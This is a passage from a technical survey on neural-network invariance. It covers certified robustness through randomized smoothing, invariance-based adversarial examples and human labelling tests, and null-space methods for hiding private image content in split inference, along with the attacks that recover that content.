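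Randomized smoothing gets round this by certifying a different classifier, one that adds Gaussian noise to the input many times and takes a vote. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the top two classes receive shares $p_A$ and $p_B$ of the votes, the winner stays the same for every change shorter than

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. With $\sigma=0.5$ and shares of 90% and 10%, $R$ is 0.64. A finite number of votes only estimates the shares, so a valid certificate uses a lower confidence bound for $p_A$ and an upper one for $p_B$. Of several ways to derive a guarantee from noisy votes, *Position* (2025) finds that the approach behind this formula has performed best.

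The formula treats all directions alike. Pfrommer, Anderson and Sojoudi (2023), in *Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness*, make the classifier ignore most of them by design. They compute the first $p$ principal components of the training images, the directions in which the images vary most, and project every input onto them. They then add noise within this $p$-dimensional space, rebuild an image from each noisy version, classify it, and count the votes. If the columns of $U$ are the $p$ components, the certificate covers every change $\delta$ with

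$$\|U^\top\delta\|\le R .$$

This region is a cylinder that extends a distance $R$ in the directions the projection keeps and without limit in the $d-p$ directions it discards (its null space). For CIFAR-10 they kept 450 of 3,072 dimensions, so the certificate allows changes of any length in the other 2,622. Accuracy was 85.8%, compared with 87.8% for ordinary smoothing. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, they kept 150 dimensions, and accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.4%.

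An earlier paper, *Adversarial robustness via robust low rank representations* (2020), also added noise only within a low-dimensional subspace close to the data. This restriction was meant to allow more noise, and so a larger radius, without ruining the image.

Pfrommer and colleagues report that their certified regions on CIFAR-10 have a median volume of at least $10^{-3175}$, against $10^{-4377}$ for ordinary smoothing, an improvement of 1,202 orders of magnitude. The ratio is so large because volume scales with the 3,072nd power of radius in the 3,072-dimensional input space. A ball with the larger volume would have a radius only $10^{1202/3072}\approx2.5$ times that of the original. On SVHN the same calculation gives a factor of about 7.6.

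Even this describes the average direction, not the worst one. The radii in the projected space were similar to those of ordinary smoothing, so the guarantee improves only in the discarded directions and is about the same as before against an attacker who stays within the 450 retained ones.

An unprotected network can be sensitive to directions in which the data hardly vary. In a separate test, Pfrommer and colleagues restricted an attack on an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier to the 2,452 principal components that account for only 1% of the variance in the images. The attack succeeded about as often as an unrestricted one when it could change each pixel by roughly four times as much. Projection removes this weakness, but it also discards any genuine content in those directions. The certificate guarantees only that the classifier's answer will stay the same, even if a change in that content should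 alter it.

Projecting an image onto the subspace after adding Gaussian noise gives the same distribution as projecting it first and then adding noise of the same strength within the subspace, so the votes are the same. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) covers this case with a general rule that any fixed projection or repair applied to the noisy input keeps the ordinary certificate valid.

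If a system discards noisy inputs that look unrealistic, or on which the classifier is unsure, the formula must still use each class's share of all draws, because the fraction kept can change as the input moves. For example, if the system discards nine of every ten noisy inputs and the classifier assigns 90% of the rest to one class, that class's share of all draws is only 9%.

Khilji and colleagues give an example with a one-dimensional input of −0.1 and noise of standard deviation 1. The system keeps a noisy value only if it is below −1, where the answer is class 0, or above 1, where it is class 1. Class 0 accounts for 57.6% of the kept values, and using the shares of kept values in the formula gives a radius of 0.19. This is too large, because the decision changes at zero, only 0.1 from the input. Using each class's share of all draws instead (18.4% and 13.6%) gives exactly 0.1. They also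 prove that the shares of kept values are safe to use when the kept region is convex. The region in this example is not convex, because it consists of two separate pieces.

Certification usually takes tens of thousands of runs of the network per input. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reduces this computation nearly tenfold on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and by up to 494 times on small devices such as the Raspberry Pi, while obtaining stronger certificates than ordinary smoothing. It replaces most of the sampling with calculations in a low-dimensional space of output probabilities. Because this space does not describe the inputs, the method does not make the network insensitive to any more of its input.

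## When a network ignores something it should not

The defences in the previous section are all meant to keep a network's output the same when its input changes. This is the right goal only if the input still shows the same thing. If someone redraws a 3 as a 5 and the network still classifies it as a 3, the network is wrong, but a robustness score would count the unchanged output as a success.

The redrawn 5 is an invariance-based adversarial example, an input whose true content has been changed without changing the network's answer. A network prone to this error has excessive invariance. Researchers usually treat the label people give an input as its true content.

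### Same scores, different picture

An ordinary network discards information at many layers, so it is hard to tell what has been lost. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) built a classifier that discards nothing until its last step. Their invertible network $F$ turns an image of $d$ numbers into another list of $d$ numbers, and $F^{-1}$ turns any such list back into an image. The classifier uses only the first $C$ numbers, $z_s$, which are the class scores. The other $d-C$ numbers, $z_n$, hold everything else about the image.

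This makes it easy to replace the content of an image while holding its scores fixed:

1. Run image A through the network and keep its scores $z_s$.
2. Run image B through the network and keep its remainder $z_n$.
3. Join the two lists and apply $F^{-1}$.

The resulting image has A's score for every class but looks like B. This worked on handwritten digits and on ImageNet, where all 1,000 scores stayed the same. The ImageNet network was a reasonable classifier, with an error rate of 29.5%, compared with 30.4% for ResNet-18 and 24.7% for ResNet-50. Invertibility wasn't the cause, since using gradient descent to match the scores of an ordinary ResNet-152 produced the same kind of images, with approximately equal scores.

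The counting argument predicts part of this result, because 1,000 scores leave at least 149,528 of the 150,528 input dimensions free. The experiment also shows that those dimensions contain information about what the object is, which the counting argument could not establish because they might have held only lighting, background and pose.

In ordinary data, $z_s$ and $z_n$ go together. A second classifier given only $z_n$ identified digits even better than the class scores did. The joined images, which combine the scores of one class with the remainder of another, therefore have to be made deliberately.

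### What the training objective leaves out

The same paper explains the fault using mutual information, $I(a;b)$, which measures how much knowing $a$ reduces uncertainty about $b$. Since $F$ loses nothing, the information that an image $x$ carries about its label $y$ splits into two parts:

$$I(y;x)=I(y;z_s)+I(y;z_n\mid z_s).$$

Increasing the first part lowers cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. Once $z_s$ predicts the training labels well, adding further evidence to it lowers the loss only slightly. For example, if every 3 in the training data had a white dot in one corner, a network could learn to detect the dot and ignore the digit.

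Jacobsen and colleagues built a dataset with two versions. In the first, the position of a single added pixel reveals the class in the training images, and the test images lack that pixel. In the second, the background texture reveals the class in the training images, and the test images have randomly assigned textures.

Their remedy, independence cross-entropy, trains a second classifier to predict the label from $z_n$, while the network learns to prevent this and still classify correctly from $z_s$. If $z_n$ holds no information about the label, swapping it should change only the image's style. This happened with ordinary digits. The table gives percentage error rates on the altered test sets.

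| Network and training loss | Pixel removed | Texture randomised |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, cross-entropy | 73.8 | 87.8 |
| Invertible network, cross-entropy | 57.1 | 73.7 |
| Invertible network, independence cross-entropy | 34.7 | 60.0 |

The paper gets its headline improvement of up to 38 points by comparing the last row with the ResNet. On the same architecture, the new loss lowered the error by 22 and 14 points. An error of 60% is still poor when random guessing gives an error of 90%. The method also depends on the second classifier finding any label information left in $z_n$.

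### When robustness training makes it worse

For a linear classifier, resistance to small changes depends on the largest gain, while excessive invariance depends on the null space and the smallest gains. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues point out in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that these two properties can vary independently. A classifier that always gives the same answer is perfectly robust to small changes, but it also ignores every change that should alter its answer.

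Balasubramanian and colleagues argue for a tighter link, because a network with a large ratio between its largest and smallest gains must be too sensitive in some directions or too insensitive in others. This is true for a fixed ratio, but training can change the ratio. For example, reducing the top gain of the three-gain map from 3 to 1 lowers the ratio from 30 to 10 without changing the smallest gain, 0.1. The linear algebra therefore doesn't require a network that resists attacks to ignore content.

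The trouble comes from how defenders define a small change. Most use a norm ball, the set of all changes up to a fixed size, and train the network to give the same answer throughout it. The 2019 paper shows how this can go wrong. In a photograph of a tennis ball, replacing the ball with a strawberry was a change of Euclidean length 23.2, while a nearly invisible change to the same photograph had length 24.3. A norm ball large enough to include the nearly invisible change also includes the strawberry, so the network is trained to give the strawberry the same answer as the tennis ball.

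*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) turns this into a general argument. Let $\varepsilon^*$ be the size of the smallest change that would make people label an image differently. If the norm doesn't match human judgments of similarity, some images with the original label are more than $\varepsilon^*$ away from it.

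- With a radius below $\varepsilon^*$, robustness says nothing about those images, and the network may misclassify them.
- With a radius above $\varepsilon^*$, the ball contains an image with a different label, and a network that gives one answer throughout the ball gets that image wrong.

The trade-off therefore comes from the training goal. A network that ignored the invisible change and responded to the strawberry would have neither fault, but no single radius describes that behaviour. A better distance measure would be hard to find. If a distance matched human labels perfectly, anyone could use it to classify an input by finding the nearest labelled example, so constructing it is as hard as solving the classification task.

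A simple classifier from the 2019 paper rounds every pixel of a digit to black or white before classifying it. Most pixels in these images are already close to 0 or 1, so changes of almost 0.5 per pixel usually have no effect, which makes the classifier very robust. Its obvious fault is that the rounding also erases changes that matter. If someone adds strokes of brightness 0.49 to turn a 1 into a 4, the classifier still labels the image a 1.

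### Changing the digit inside a certified radius

To test real defences, Tramèr and colleagues needed digits that people would relabel after a small change. They used MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, because it was the only image dataset on which existing methods gave strong robustness. Their automated search for changes to a few pixels worked as follows:

1. Take a test digit and find the closest training digit with a different label, allowing small rotations, shifts, shears and changes of size.
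2. Group the pixels that differ into clusters.
3. Apply different subsets of the clusters, and use a generative model to pick the most convincing result.

The successful examples changed an average of 26 of the 784 pixels. When the limit was on how much each pixel could change, the researchers blended the test digit towards the matched one as far as the limit allowed. One of them also altered 50 digits by hand in a pixel editor.

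Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of people gave the digit the same new label. The few-pixel search succeeded on 55 of 100 digits. When each pixel could change by up to 0.4, the automated method succeeded on 37% of digits and the hand-made changes on 88%.

They then tested a network mathematically proven to keep the correct label on at least 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. It agreed with people on only 60% of the automated examples (the figure in the paper's introduction; the results section gives 63%) and on 12% of the hand-made ones, which is close to guessing. The proof is correct given its assumption that no change of this size alters the digit, but that assumption is false.

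The drop in agreement from about 60% to 12% is due more to the drawings than to the network. People relabelled 37% of the automated examples and 88% of the hand-made ones, so a network that always kept the original label would agree with them about 63% of the time on the first set and 12% on the second.

Undefended networks agreed with people more often. On the successful automated examples at 0.4, an undefended network agreed with people 51% of the time, compared with 16% for an adversarially trained one and 8% for one with another defence, Binary-ABS. The evidence for few-pixel changes is mixed. The 2020 paper reports 80% agreement for the undefended network, higher than for any of the five defended ones. The 2019 paper reports the same figures for the defended networks but 54% for the undefended one, slightly below two of them. Stronger evidence comes from a series of networks that Tramèr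 and colleagues trained with gradually larger radii, where agreement with people fell as the radius grew.

Ordinary accuracy tests miss the fault because curated datasets contain features that predict the label without defining it. In MNIST, for example, the number of bright pixels predicts fairly well whether a digit is an 8. Adding small rotations and shifts during training made networks' labels match people's more often, but networks trained for large radii still did worse than an undefended one. Fine-tuning to enlarge the ignored subspace, as Liu and colleagues did with vision transformers, carries the same risk and needs the same kind of check.

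### Asking people whether the content changed

The approach works for any network whose low-sensitivity directions are known:

1. Choose inputs that people label reliably.
2. Move each one along the low-sensitivity subspace or the level set, and check that the raw scores have held.
3. Mix the results with unaltered inputs, and with inputs moved equally far in random directions.
4. Ask people to label each one without telling them which is which, and let them answer "none of these".
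5. Count the inputs that received a new label separately from those that became unrecognisable.

The last step matters because Tramèr and colleagues count a changed picture as an invariance-based adversarial example only if its true label has become another valid label. If the picture has turned into noise, the network has a different weakness, since it gives a definite answer to a meaningless input.

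Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) ran the most extensive test of this kind in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. A model metamer is an input that produces nearly the same activations as a natural image or sound at some stage of a network. They made each metamer by starting from white noise and adjusting it by gradient descent until the activations matched. They kept it only if its activations were far closer to the natural input's than those of random pairs of natural inputs are to each other, and if the network gave it the same label as the natural input.

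About 20 people in each experiment sorted images into 16 categories. They were asked to name the content rather than spot differences because a network trained only to recognise objects need not preserve every visible detail. For all ten standard vision networks tested, people recognised metamers from later stages less often, and they were close to guessing at the last stages. Many of those last-stage images looked like noise. Results were similar for two speech networks, where people picked the spoken word from 793 options.

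Adversarial training made metamers easier for people to recognise. A network can improve on this test and still get worse on the digit test, because the two measure different things. Tramèr and colleagues limited the size of the change and looked at the final answer, while Feather and colleagues matched hidden activations and set no limit on how far the image could move. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, greater robustness did not reliably predict more recognisable metamers (the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant).

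The result also depends on how the search picks an image from the many that would match. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) used a gradient-free search and found images further from the original than metamers. For the late layers of standard networks, other networks still classified these images much more accurately than metamers. An unrecognisable metamer proves that the network treats some meaningless input like a real one, but not that most of its invariances produce such matches.

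### Visible distortions and walks along level sets

In *Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations*, Berardino, Ballé and colleagues (2017) measured how easily people notice the image changes to which a chosen network layer is most and least sensitive. These changes, called eigen-distortions, are the eigenvectors of $J^\top J$ with the largest and smallest eigenvalues, where $J$ is the layer's Jacobian. In each trial, a person saw a photograph and a distorted copy for one second each and said which looked more distorted. The detection threshold was the distortion strength at which people were right 75% of the time.

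If a layer's sensitivity resembles a person's, a change along its least sensitive direction should have to be much stronger than one along its most sensitive direction before a person can see it. In a test with ten people and six photographs, the early layers of the image classifier VGG16 matched human vision better than its later ones. In the later layers, the changes that should have been hardest to see generally became easier to see.

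A second experiment, with 19 people, compared models fitted to human ratings of image quality. A convolutional network with 436,908 parameters had a correlation of 0.86 with the ratings, and a 12-parameter model of early human vision had a correlation of 0.82. But the smaller model predicted the thresholds much better, so the similar correlations did not reveal a large difference in what the models ignored.

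The sample is small, with six photographs and two directions per photograph. The deepest layer tested has fewer outputs than the image has pixels, so many directions share the smallest eigenvalue of zero and the algorithm returns an arbitrary one. *Discriminating image representations with principal distortions* (2024) adds that the method can't distinguish two models that share extreme directions and differ only in between. A visible distortion need not change what the picture shows, so this test can find a mismatch with human vision without finding a mislabelled object.

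Level-set traversal directly changes an image's content while limiting the drop in the network's confidence in the original class. Balasubramanian and colleagues choose a source image and a target image from another class. At each step, they take the difference between the target and the current image, remove its component along the gradient of the loss, and move the current image by 1% of what remains. They then take a small step against the gradient to lower the loss and restore any lost confidence. They repeat this for up to 400 steps, stopping early if confidence in the source class falls by more than 0.2.

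They tried about 1,000 ImageNet source images with five targets each. For a standard ResNet-50, the final images differed from their targets by a root mean square of 0.008 per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. On the straight line from source to final image, the network's average confidence in the source class was 96%. They relied on similarity measures and their own inspection, and ran no test with people. The conclusion is safe for differences this small, but some images made for adversarially trained networks showed visible traces of the source, and a test with people would have been useful for those.

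Jacobsen and colleagues explained in their 2018 paper that when a network labels an image that looks like a terrier "goose", it has ignored a change of content relative to the goose image, but it has also overreacted to a tiny perturbation of the terrier image. The perturbation here has a root mean square of 0.008 over 150,528 values, a Euclidean length of only about 3, so an ordinary attack starting from the terrier might have found a similar image. The walk adds evidence that the goose region is connected, even though confidence in "goose" falls almost to zero on the straight line between a real goose and a terrier altered by a standard attack.

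The ImageNet results of Balasubramanian and colleagues give mixed support to their conclusion that adversarial training makes insensitivity worse. They averaged the model's confidence in the source class over triangles formed by a source image and two final images. Adversarial training raised this average from 0.56 to 0.83 for ResNet-50 but lowered it from 0.68 to 0.59 for DeiT-S, a vision transformer. For both models, it also left the final images further from their targets.

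### Vision-language models

Models that answer questions about images can have a similar fault. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) blurred the part of the image that each question was about and measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the next-token probabilities before and after. In six open-weight models with up to 32 billion parameters, the divergence was below 0.05 for 40% to 97% of samples, depending on the model and benchmark. When Zhang blurred the whole image instead, the divergence for one of the models was below 0.05 on only 6% of samples.

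The blur did affect the models' internal image representations, but it rarely changed their answers. On 83 low-sensitivity samples, a simple classifier that read the output of each model's image encoder, the first stage of processing, could tell blurred images from clean ones 72% to 79% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The model's top answer changed on only 2% to 11% of those samples.

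Low sensitivity to blur isn't always an error. The rest of the image may be enough to answer the question, or the blurred object may still be recognisable. On one benchmark that asks whether objects are present, the model Qwen3-VL was wrong on 10.5% of the least sensitive fifth of samples and on none of the most sensitive fifth. On another benchmark the pattern reversed, with errors on 15% of the least sensitive fifth and 25% of the most sensitive. The measure also saturates when a model is confident. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.999 to 0.99, the divergence is about 0.007, far below the cut-off, even though the gap between the scores for "yes" and "no" has shrunk by a third.

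### Telling useful invariance from harmful invariance

One reply to all of this is that a classifier is supposed to ignore things. A digit reader should ignore slant and stroke width, and a speech recogniser should ignore whose voice it is. A large null space is therefore no evidence of a fault, and neither is a long level set. What matters is whether people would change the label when the input moves along it:

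| | People keep the label | People change the label |
|---|---|---|
| **Network keeps its answer** | Useful invariance | Excessive invariance |
| **Network changes its answer** | Excessive sensitivity | Correct, if the new answers match |

A robustness test covers only the left-hand column. *Language-Guided Invariance Probing of Vision-Language Models* (2025) covers both columns for models that score how well a caption $c$ fits an image $I$. Its invariance error is the average of $|s(I,c)-s(I,c')|$ over rewordings $c'$ that keep the meaning. Its positive rate is how often the true caption scores higher than one with the wrong object, colour or number. A model that gave every caption the same score would have an invariance error of zero, and its failure would show only in the positive rate. *PARC* (2025) made a similar comparison across 22 vision-language models and found that they handled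 rewording better than changes that alter the expected answer.

Comparing several networks can help when asking people is too expensive. Feather and colleagues found that people tended to recognise a network's metamers if other networks did too, which suggests that many of the harmful invariances are specific to a single network. In *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025), images optimised to match several networks at once could look natural and recognisable even when matched at late layers. But networks can also share a fault. The samples on which Zhang's six models were insensitive overlapped considerably, with an average rank correlation of 0.40 between models, and the altered digits misled networks with quite different defences.

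Whether an invariance is useful also depends on the task. In *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025) measured the smallest image changes that models such as GPT-4o and InternVL2.5 could detect, and found that the models were far less perceptive than people. In one test of contrast, people noticed a change of about 2.3 steps from level 10, while nine of 16 open-weight models detected no differences between levels 10 and 20. Ignoring such a change is safe for a model that names animals, but not for one that checks photographs for faded printing.

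## Hiding private content by changing the part of the data a network ignores

If a network ignores part of its input, the owner of the data can change that part before sending it and still get the same answer. If the network's first layer has matrix $W$, the input can be split into $x=x_{\text{used}}+x_{\text{ignored}}$, where $x_{\text{ignored}}$ is in the null space of $W$. The owner can send $x_{\text{used}}$ alone, or send $x_{\text{used}}+n$, where $n$ is any vector in the null space, such as random noise projected onto it or the ignored component of another picture. The layer's output is the same either way because $Wn=0$.

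### Deleting features a predictor does not need

*Cleaning the Null Space* (Xu, Cao and colleagues, 2017) covers any predictor whose first step is linear, and proposes deleting the part of the input that this step ignores. A companion paper, *Enhancing the Privacy of Predictors* (Xu, Shah and colleagues, 2017), gives a small example. A company needs to know $x_1-x_2$, and its clients want to keep $x_1+2x_2$ confidential. Moving along $(1,1)$ doesn't change $x_1-x_2$, so each client removes the component in that direction. Clients with features (3, 1) and (4, 2) both end up with (1, −1), and the company still gets the right answer, 2. Their confidential values are 5 and 8, which nobody can compute exactly from the cleaned features because both clients' cleaned features are the same.

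When removing the exact null space doesn't hide enough, the method also removes directions that have a small effect on the desired prediction. It estimates a linear predictor of the confidential labels from training data. It then ranks directions by the ratio of their squared effect on the desired prediction to their squared effect on the confidential one, and removes them starting with the lowest ratio. It stops when the squared change in the desired prediction reaches a chosen limit, $\varepsilon$.

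The results depend heavily on what the adversary does. On a dataset with 294 features and six labels, Xu and colleagues set $\varepsilon=0.01$ and kept one label confidential. An adversary who applied an ordinary predictor to the cleaned features had a squared error of 3.659, but one who cleaned some training data in the same way and retrained the predictor on it had an error of 0.043. With five confidential labels, retraining reduced the error from 0.796 to 0.289. Most of the apparent privacy came from testing against a predictor that hadn't been trained on cleaned data.

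The same paper counts a case as "complete privacy" if the adversary's error is larger than the error of a prediction from the average feature vector. With one confidential label, retraining lowered the share of such cases from 82% to 42%.

Cleaning still hid the confidential labels better than the Laplace mechanism, a standard way of adding differential-privacy noise. When both methods caused an error of 0.01 in the desired prediction, the adversary's error on five confidential labels was 0.289 with cleaning and 0.009 with Laplace noise. This is expected, because the noise goes in every direction while cleaning targets the labels it has to hide. The result is little evidence about attributes that nobody listed.

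### Stripping features before they reach a server

The owner of a raw image often can't delete any of its content without changing the first layer's output, since the first layer of a network such as ResNet-50 generically has no null space. Later layers may be narrower. In split inference, a phone or camera runs the first layers of a network and sends the resulting features, instead of the image, to a server that runs the rest. However, *Measuring and Controlling Split Layer Privacy Leakage Using Fisher Information* (2022) explains that attackers can reconstruct private inputs from such features, even without knowing the device's part of the model.

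Samragh, Triastcyn and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Information Obfuscation for Split Inference of Neural Networks*, strip the features of what the server doesn't need. Here $W$ is the first linear layer on the server and $z$ is the feature vector:

1. The device computes $z$ and its components $\alpha_k$ along the singular vectors of $W$.
2. It drops every component with a gain of zero, which leaves the server's output unchanged.
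3. If the client accepts some loss of accuracy, it drops further components, starting with the smallest gain $s_k$. Dropping a set of them changes the layer's output by $\sqrt{\sum\alpha_k^2s_k^2}$.
4. It sends the remaining coefficients, and the server rebuilds the stripped feature vector from them.

This also saves bandwidth, because the device sends only the coefficients it keeps. Cryptographic methods that run a network on encrypted data hide far more, but Samragh and colleagues say the best such method of the time needed about half an hour and 32 gigabytes of traffic for one ImageNet image.

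Dropping the components with the smallest gains first is optimal if the components are independent and Gaussian with equal variance. Each component then carries the same amount of information, so dropping those with the smallest gains affects the output least for the amount of information removed. Real features may not meet these conditions. A component of size 10 with a gain of 0.1 contributes as much to the output as a component of size 1 with a gain of 1. Samragh and colleagues therefore train the network to produce nearly independent Gaussian features and to tolerate missing components.

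The adversary used to test the method knew the whole model, the training data and the stripping procedure, and trained a new network on stripped features to predict a hidden attribute. The server's tasks included reading digits, where the adversary tried to identify the writer, and recognising gender in photographs, where the adversary tried to identify which of 530 celebrities was shown. Stripping the features and running more layers on the device both lowered the adversary's accuracy. In most cases the trade-off between privacy and accuracy on the server's task was better than with adversarial training, which has to know the hidden attribute in advance.

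Samragh and colleagues report that removing only the zero-gain components lowered the adversary's accuracy at every split, which is puzzling for the splits before a convolutional layer. Their three convolutional layers receive 3, 16 and 32 channels and have 16, 32 and 64 kernels. If the kernels move one pixel at a time, the counting rule gives these layers more outputs than inputs, so they generically have no null space. The benefit is much easier to explain at the fully connected layers, the first of which reduces the features to 128 numbers.

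The most informative test used a network that detects whether a celebrity is smiling. The device kept a single component of the features, and the adversary tried to predict six other attributes. Stripping hid gender, make-up and lipstick well, while adversarial training against gender hid gender but not make-up or lipstick. After stripping, the adversary could still predict high cheekbones and an open mouth. Both are common in smiling faces, so any method that preserves the smile prediction also reveals information about them.

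Some systems save bandwidth by sending only a few nonzero activations. The positions of those activations may reveal as much about the input as their values. *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference* (2026) tests how well the input can be reconstructed from each separately, both by an attacker with full access to the model and by a server that has only auxiliary data.

### Rating a layer's leakage by the rank of its Jacobian

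Training an adversary for every layer and every attribute is slow, and it can't cover attacks nobody has tried. Huang, Huang and Meng propose rating each layer by the rank of its Jacobian with respect to the input (*Intermediate Outputs Are More Sensitive Than You Think*, 2024). A higher rank means the layer responds to more independent changes in the input, so its features could reveal more about it.

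They multiply the layer's outputs by random vectors, compute the gradient of each product with respect to the input, and count how many eigenvalues make up 95% of the total for these gradients. In their networks this count, the rank, fell early in training and then rose again. The table shows how far the rank had risen above its minimum by the end of training, and the accuracy of a membership inference attack, which uses the layer's outputs to decide whether an image was in the training data.

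| Network and data | Convolutional layer | Rise in rank from its minimum | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 1 | 0.1% | 54.8% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 3 | 91% | 69.4% |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 5 | 1,511% | 72.9% |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1 | 7% | 69.0% |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 3 | 783% | 72.6% |
| One-layer network, MNIST | 1 | 0.8% | 78.3% |

Within each network, the layers with a larger rise were easier to attack. This pattern did not hold across networks, since the one-layer network had one of the smallest rises but the highest attack accuracy.

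Huang and colleagues' rating may rank layers in the wrong order for someone sending private images to a server, because membership inference concerns the training data, not the contents of a new image. They rate deeper layers as riskier, while Samragh and colleagues found that features from deeper layers revealed less about hidden attributes. Both results can be true, because deeper layers can respond differently to training images while discarding most of what any image shows.

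The rank estimate also has problems. The procedure sums the gradients over a batch of images before counting, so positive and negative derivatives can cancel, as they do in an averaged Jacobian. The 95% rule also discards small gains that an attacker could still exploit. If a layer has gains of 10 and 1, the larger accounts for 99% of the sum of squares, so the rule gives a rank of one. But an attacker who receives exact features can recover both components by dividing each by its gain.

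Even an exact rank would not show what content a layer passes on, since a single direction could be enough to reveal a person's sex and a hundred could reveal only the lighting. *Quantifying Privacy Leakage in Split Inference via Fisher-Approximated Shannon Information Analysis* (2025) measures how much information the transmitted features hold about the raw input, which is closer to the actual concern. Such a measure still needs to be checked against an adversary looking for a particular attribute.

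### Overwriting with another picture

Li and Short used overwriting to make a picture look like one thing to a person and another to a network. Let $H$ be the picture whose class they want to send in secret and $C$ the cover picture. They project each one and combine

$$S=0.2\,H_{\text{used}}+a\,C_{\text{ignored}},$$

with $a$ usually around 0.5. The factor of 0.2 is the reduced contrast that keeps the result within the pixel range. A person sees the cover with some noise on it, and the network classifies $S$ exactly as it would classify $0.2H$.

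In one example, a 2 was hidden under a cover image of a 7, and the network classified the result as a 2 with 99.9% confidence. Pictures from other datasets also worked as covers for digits. With pictures of clothing, the network classified a shirt hidden under a pair of trousers as a shirt with only 86.4% confidence. The faded shirt on its own also scored 86.4%, so the trousers did not lower the confidence. Fading had blurred the shirt's collar and buttons, and the network gave a 13.4% probability to a T-shirt.

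Most of the hidden picture $H$ is missing from $S$, although Li and Short call this image steganography. Their digit classifier uses 32 of the 784 input dimensions, so $S$ contains 32 numbers derived from $H$, and the other 752 dimensions come from the cover. The recipient can read the class but can't recover the original picture from these numbers alone. This helps someone hiding private data, because overwriting the ignored component with an unrelated picture removes as much information as deleting it.

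The method needs a large null space, which fully connected networks often have. Li and Short suggest deliberately training a network with a large null space so that any cover will work, but anyone with that network's weights can then fool it in the same way. Li and Short add that adversarial training can't fix this weakness, because it comes from the architecture.

### Overwriting with noise

Chen and colleagues consider a user who wants a third-party server to analyse sensitive images with a known model. The user adds null-space vectors to each image, choosing their coefficients to make the mean squared difference from the original as large as possible. In the test on CIFAR-10, they compared the result with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1:

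| Measure | Null-space change | Gaussian noise | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to the original (SSIM, lower hides more) | 0.4719 | 0.6825 | Null-space change |
| Distance from the original (LPIPS, higher hides more) | 0.2031 | 0.3007 | Gaussian noise |
| Loss of accuracy, in percentage points | 0 | 32.46 | Null-space change |

The null-space change clearly preserves accuracy better. Whether it hides the image better depends on the metric. SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure in small regions of the two images, while LPIPS compares the features that a trained network extracts from them. Chen and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of change give a similar level of privacy. But both metrics measure only how much the altered image differs from the original, and a photographic negative would also look very different while hiding nothing. A test of privacy must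 include an attempt to undo the change.

Choosing the noise to look as different as possible from the original can itself reveal information. In the example of a layer that adds two pixels, suppose the original values are $(0.9,0.5)$. If both pixels must stay between 0 and 1 and their sum must stay at 1.4, the most different pair is $(0.4,1.0)$. Anyone who knows the rule can infer that the first pixel was originally brighter, because the most different pair would have been $(1.0,0.4)$ if the second had been brighter. Drawing the new first pixel at random between 0.4 and 1, independently of its old value, would reveal only the sum. Chen and colleagues' optimisation uses a penalty instead of a strict pixel limit and may not reach the exact maximum, but its result still depends on the ignored component that it should conceal.

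Adding noise to the ignored component instead of replacing it has a further weakness if the owner sends the same image more than once, because a recipient can average out the noise without knowing anything about the network. Suppose an ignored coordinate has a standard deviation of 1 across images and the owner adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 3 to each copy. For Gaussian values, one release leaves 90% of the coordinate's variance uncertain, while the average of 100 releases leaves about 8%. Replacing the coordinate avoids this problem because the releases then contain nothing of its original value.

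### What someone with the weights recovers

Overwriting offers no more protection than deletion against anyone who knows $W$. With the null-space basis $B$ as before, the recipient of a release $r=x_{\text{used}}+n$ computes

$$r-BB^\top r=x_{\text{used}} .$$

The noise disappears, however strong it is, and the used component is recovered exactly. Every attribute that someone can compute from that component leaks, including those unrelated to the network's task.

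In Chen and colleagues' scenario, the server that runs the model has its weights and can do this itself. Their modified ResNet-50 ignores only 512 of 3,072 dimensions, so the server would recover the other 83% without error. The disguise works only against people who see the image but don't have the model. Bradshaw acknowledges a similar limit for his masking, which he says gives "a model-tied leakage profile rather than semantic security".

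The recipient can then use the recovered component to estimate the rest. Suppose a visible coordinate $u$ and a hidden coordinate $h$ both have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The best linear guess for $h$ is $0.9u$, and the variance of its error is

$$1-0.9^2=0.19 .$$

So only 19% of the hidden coordinate's variance remains uncertain. If both coordinates are Gaussian and $u=2$, the guess is 1.8, and the true value lies between about 0.95 and 2.65 with 95% probability. Without $u$, the 95% range would be −1.96 to 1.96.

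With many coordinates, the same calculation uses their covariance matrix. If $\Sigma_{uu}$ and $\Sigma_{hh}$ are the covariances of the visible and hidden parts and $\Sigma_{hu}$ is the covariance between them, the uncertainty that remains after the best linear guess is

$$\Sigma_{hh}-\Sigma_{hu}\Sigma_{uu}^{-1}\Sigma_{uh} .$$

An attacker can estimate all of these matrices from public images of the same kind. Neighbouring pixels in photographs are strongly correlated, and nothing ensures that a network's singular vectors separate the image into uncorrelated parts. A nonlinear guesser can also use relationships that correlations don't capture.

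### Infinitely many originals, but not equally likely ones

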